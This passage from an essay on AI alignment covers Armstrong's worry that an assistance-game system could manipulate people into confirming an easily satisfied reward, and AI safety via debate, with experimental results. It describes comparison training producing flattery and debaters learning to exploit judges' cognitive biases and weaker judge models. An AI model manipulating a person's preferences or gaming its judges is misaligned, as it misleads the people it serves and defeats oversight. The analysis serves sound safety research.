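Stuart Armstrong had raised this objection to assistance games earlier, in *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (2016). He argued that a system able to predict and manipulate people could force them to confirm that some easily satisfied reward was the correct one. Paul Christiano and a commenter called jessicata replied that this misdescribes the game, because the person's reward is fixed before the system acts and what people say is only evidence of it.

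In the travel example, suppose Ana already prefers either quiet or speed, with equal probability, and the wrong kind of journey is worth nothing to her. If the assistant knows that the leading question always gets the same answer, it learns nothing by asking it. Its best option is then to gamble on speed, which has an expected value of 5. Asking the neutral question has an expected value of 6, so the assistant asks that one.

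If the assistant mistakenly believes that Ana answers leading questions truthfully, it expects 6 from either question and has no reason to prefer the leading one. Christiano made this point in general terms, and said he couldn't construct a Bayesian system that would manipulate people the way Armstrong described. But the assistant might still ask the leading question by chance, and it would then misread everyone who wanted quiet.

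Armstrong replied that designers might model people as perfectly rational. That model would imply that someone who was forcibly given heroin and then asked for more had wanted to be forcibly given it all along. A system that could foresee the request might therefore count the request as a reason to give the drug. He also said that most proposals for value learning don't prevent the system from influencing the person's values, and he hadn't seen a decent one that did.

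The defenders are right about the game as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define it, because nothing the robot does can change θ. Whether a real system has this protection depends on how its designers connect θ to what people say and do, which Christiano accepted is very difficult to specify. A system that takes people's answers at face value, as Ana's first assistant did, lacks this protection. This is a practical concern, since comparison training can produce flattery. The defence also requires people to have a preference before they are asked about it. When they make up their preferences on the spot, as some of the annotators in the previous section seem to have done, the wording of the question may help create those preferences.

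### Debate as help for the judge

Even a neutral question doesn't help if the person can't judge the answer. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems debate such questions. Each system argues for a different answer and tries to expose flaws in the other's case, and training rewards the one that a person judges to have won. They hoped that telling the truth would be the best strategy, because it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie.

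A debate can reduce a question too large for the judge to one the judge can answer. Suppose two systems disagree about the total of a budget with 1,024 lines, and the judge has time to check only one line. The system defending the total must also state a total for each half. If the overall figure is wrong and the halves add up to it, at least one half must be wrong too, and the opponent picks that half. The systems repeat this with the chosen half, and after ten rounds a single line remains, which the judge compares with a receipt. The judge will catch a system that defended a false total, provided that its opponent can find the error, and will not fault a system whose figures were all correct.

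*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that in the proposal's image experiments, debaters revealed information that helped a limited judge classify pictures more accurately. Later studies often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong, and the judge can question it. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy when the debaters could read a passage that the judge couldn't see. When the debaters had no such advantage, judges did not consistently do better with debate than on their own.

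In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1% and did better than consultancy. People who began with sceptical views gained about as much as those who accepted the scientific consensus.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on unfamiliar topics in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. They recruited roughly equal numbers of people who began with true and false general beliefs about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated a specific claim, with three short turns each. The researchers also used weaker AI models as judges.

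| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, debate and a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The gain for individual people is statistically significant but less impressive than it looks. Before the debate, they were right less than half the time when choosing between two statements. Guessing at random would have raised their accuracy to 50%, so about half of the 16-point gain could have come from people merely losing confidence in a false belief. The weighted vote is more encouraging because it ended well above 50%. The results for model judges are mixed, with a significant gain for GPT-5.2, a significant loss for Gemma, and a fall for Claude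 Sonnet 4 that could be due to chance.

Judges can also respond to how a debater argues rather than to the evidence. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that changes in presentation moved the verdicts of 369 people by 8.6 percentage points on average, whichever side was right. If training rewards the winner of each debate, debaters may learn to exploit such weaknesses. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which training debaters with a weaker model as judge improved accuracy on mathematical problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. They cite another in which debate training led to less exploitation of flaws in the reward than a standard method that uses AI feedback.

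### The missing answer key

All these accuracy figures depend on an answer key that the researchers had and the judges didn't. Carro and colleagues wrote a true and a false version of each claim, and Liu and colleagues used detective stories with a known culprit. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* also covers only subjects where researchers can verify the answer.

Questions of value have no such answer key. Suppose two AI systems debate how many votes the person with millions of software copies in Shah's example should have. Part of the dispute would be factual, such as whether one person could then decide every election, and debate might well help a judge there. But the judge would also have to decide which voting rule is fairer, and the debate can't produce evidence that settles this. Researchers could record who won and how confident the judges were, but they couldn't calculate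 how often the judges were right.

Experiments with known answers show that agreement among judges can be a misleading substitute for an answer key. Carro and colleagues formed panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, prompting some to hold true beliefs about the topic and others false ones. Requiring the panel to agree lowered its accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. In panels where most judges had been given the true belief, accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%. Without the answer key, researchers would have seen only that the judges had resolved their disagreement. Discussing a debate in groups barely changed people's accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

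Good results on factual questions are still some reason to use debate for questions of value, since a method that helps people notice bad arguments about aircraft may also help them notice bad arguments about voting. But nobody can check this inference by counting correct answers.

### Whether considered judgement is enough

One reply is that perhaps people cannot be wrong about questions of value if they have the relevant facts, enough time and freedom from manipulation, because whatever they then conclude is what they value. In the discussion of Armstrong's post, Christiano attributed a related view to Russell, though he warned that he might have misunderstood Russell. On that view, people have preferences about how to think through moral questions, and an AI system should learn those preferences and then do the thinking in a way people endorse, rather than infer their opinions on remote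 questions from their behaviour.

This makes the task easier in one respect, because Ana can probably say that she would want to hear both sides and not be rushed, even if she has no opinion about votes for copied people. It also allows consistency tests like those in the previous section, which need no answer key. Researchers could repeat a debate with the speakers in the opposite order, and if Ana's verdict changed, the conditions weren't good enough.

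Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, doubted that AI would help people much with this kind of thinking. He expected moral philosophy to be one of the last activities to benefit, because it is hard to say what we are doing when we try to work out our values, or how we would recognise a correct solution. He also worried that most people may be wrong about what their values are. Christiano answered that this is a separate problem from controlling AI, and that designers don't need to settle such questions before building it. He tentatively expected philosophical mistakes to do only modest harm for some time. This view is a reason to keep options open, but it doesn't explain how to tell when a person's judgement is good enough to act on.

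The remedy for steering would make the system follow what Ana would have concluded if nobody had turned it on. It could not then manipulate her, but it also could not help her with a question she is unable to judge alone. The method of Armstrong and colleagues allows a compromise, because it works with any fixed policy in place of switching the system off. Designers could define the objective as what Ana would conclude after a debate under rules they had chosen in advance, and the system could then gain nothing by departing from those rules. But if two reasonable sets of rules led her to different conclusions, the designers would have no correct answer to check against when choosing between them.
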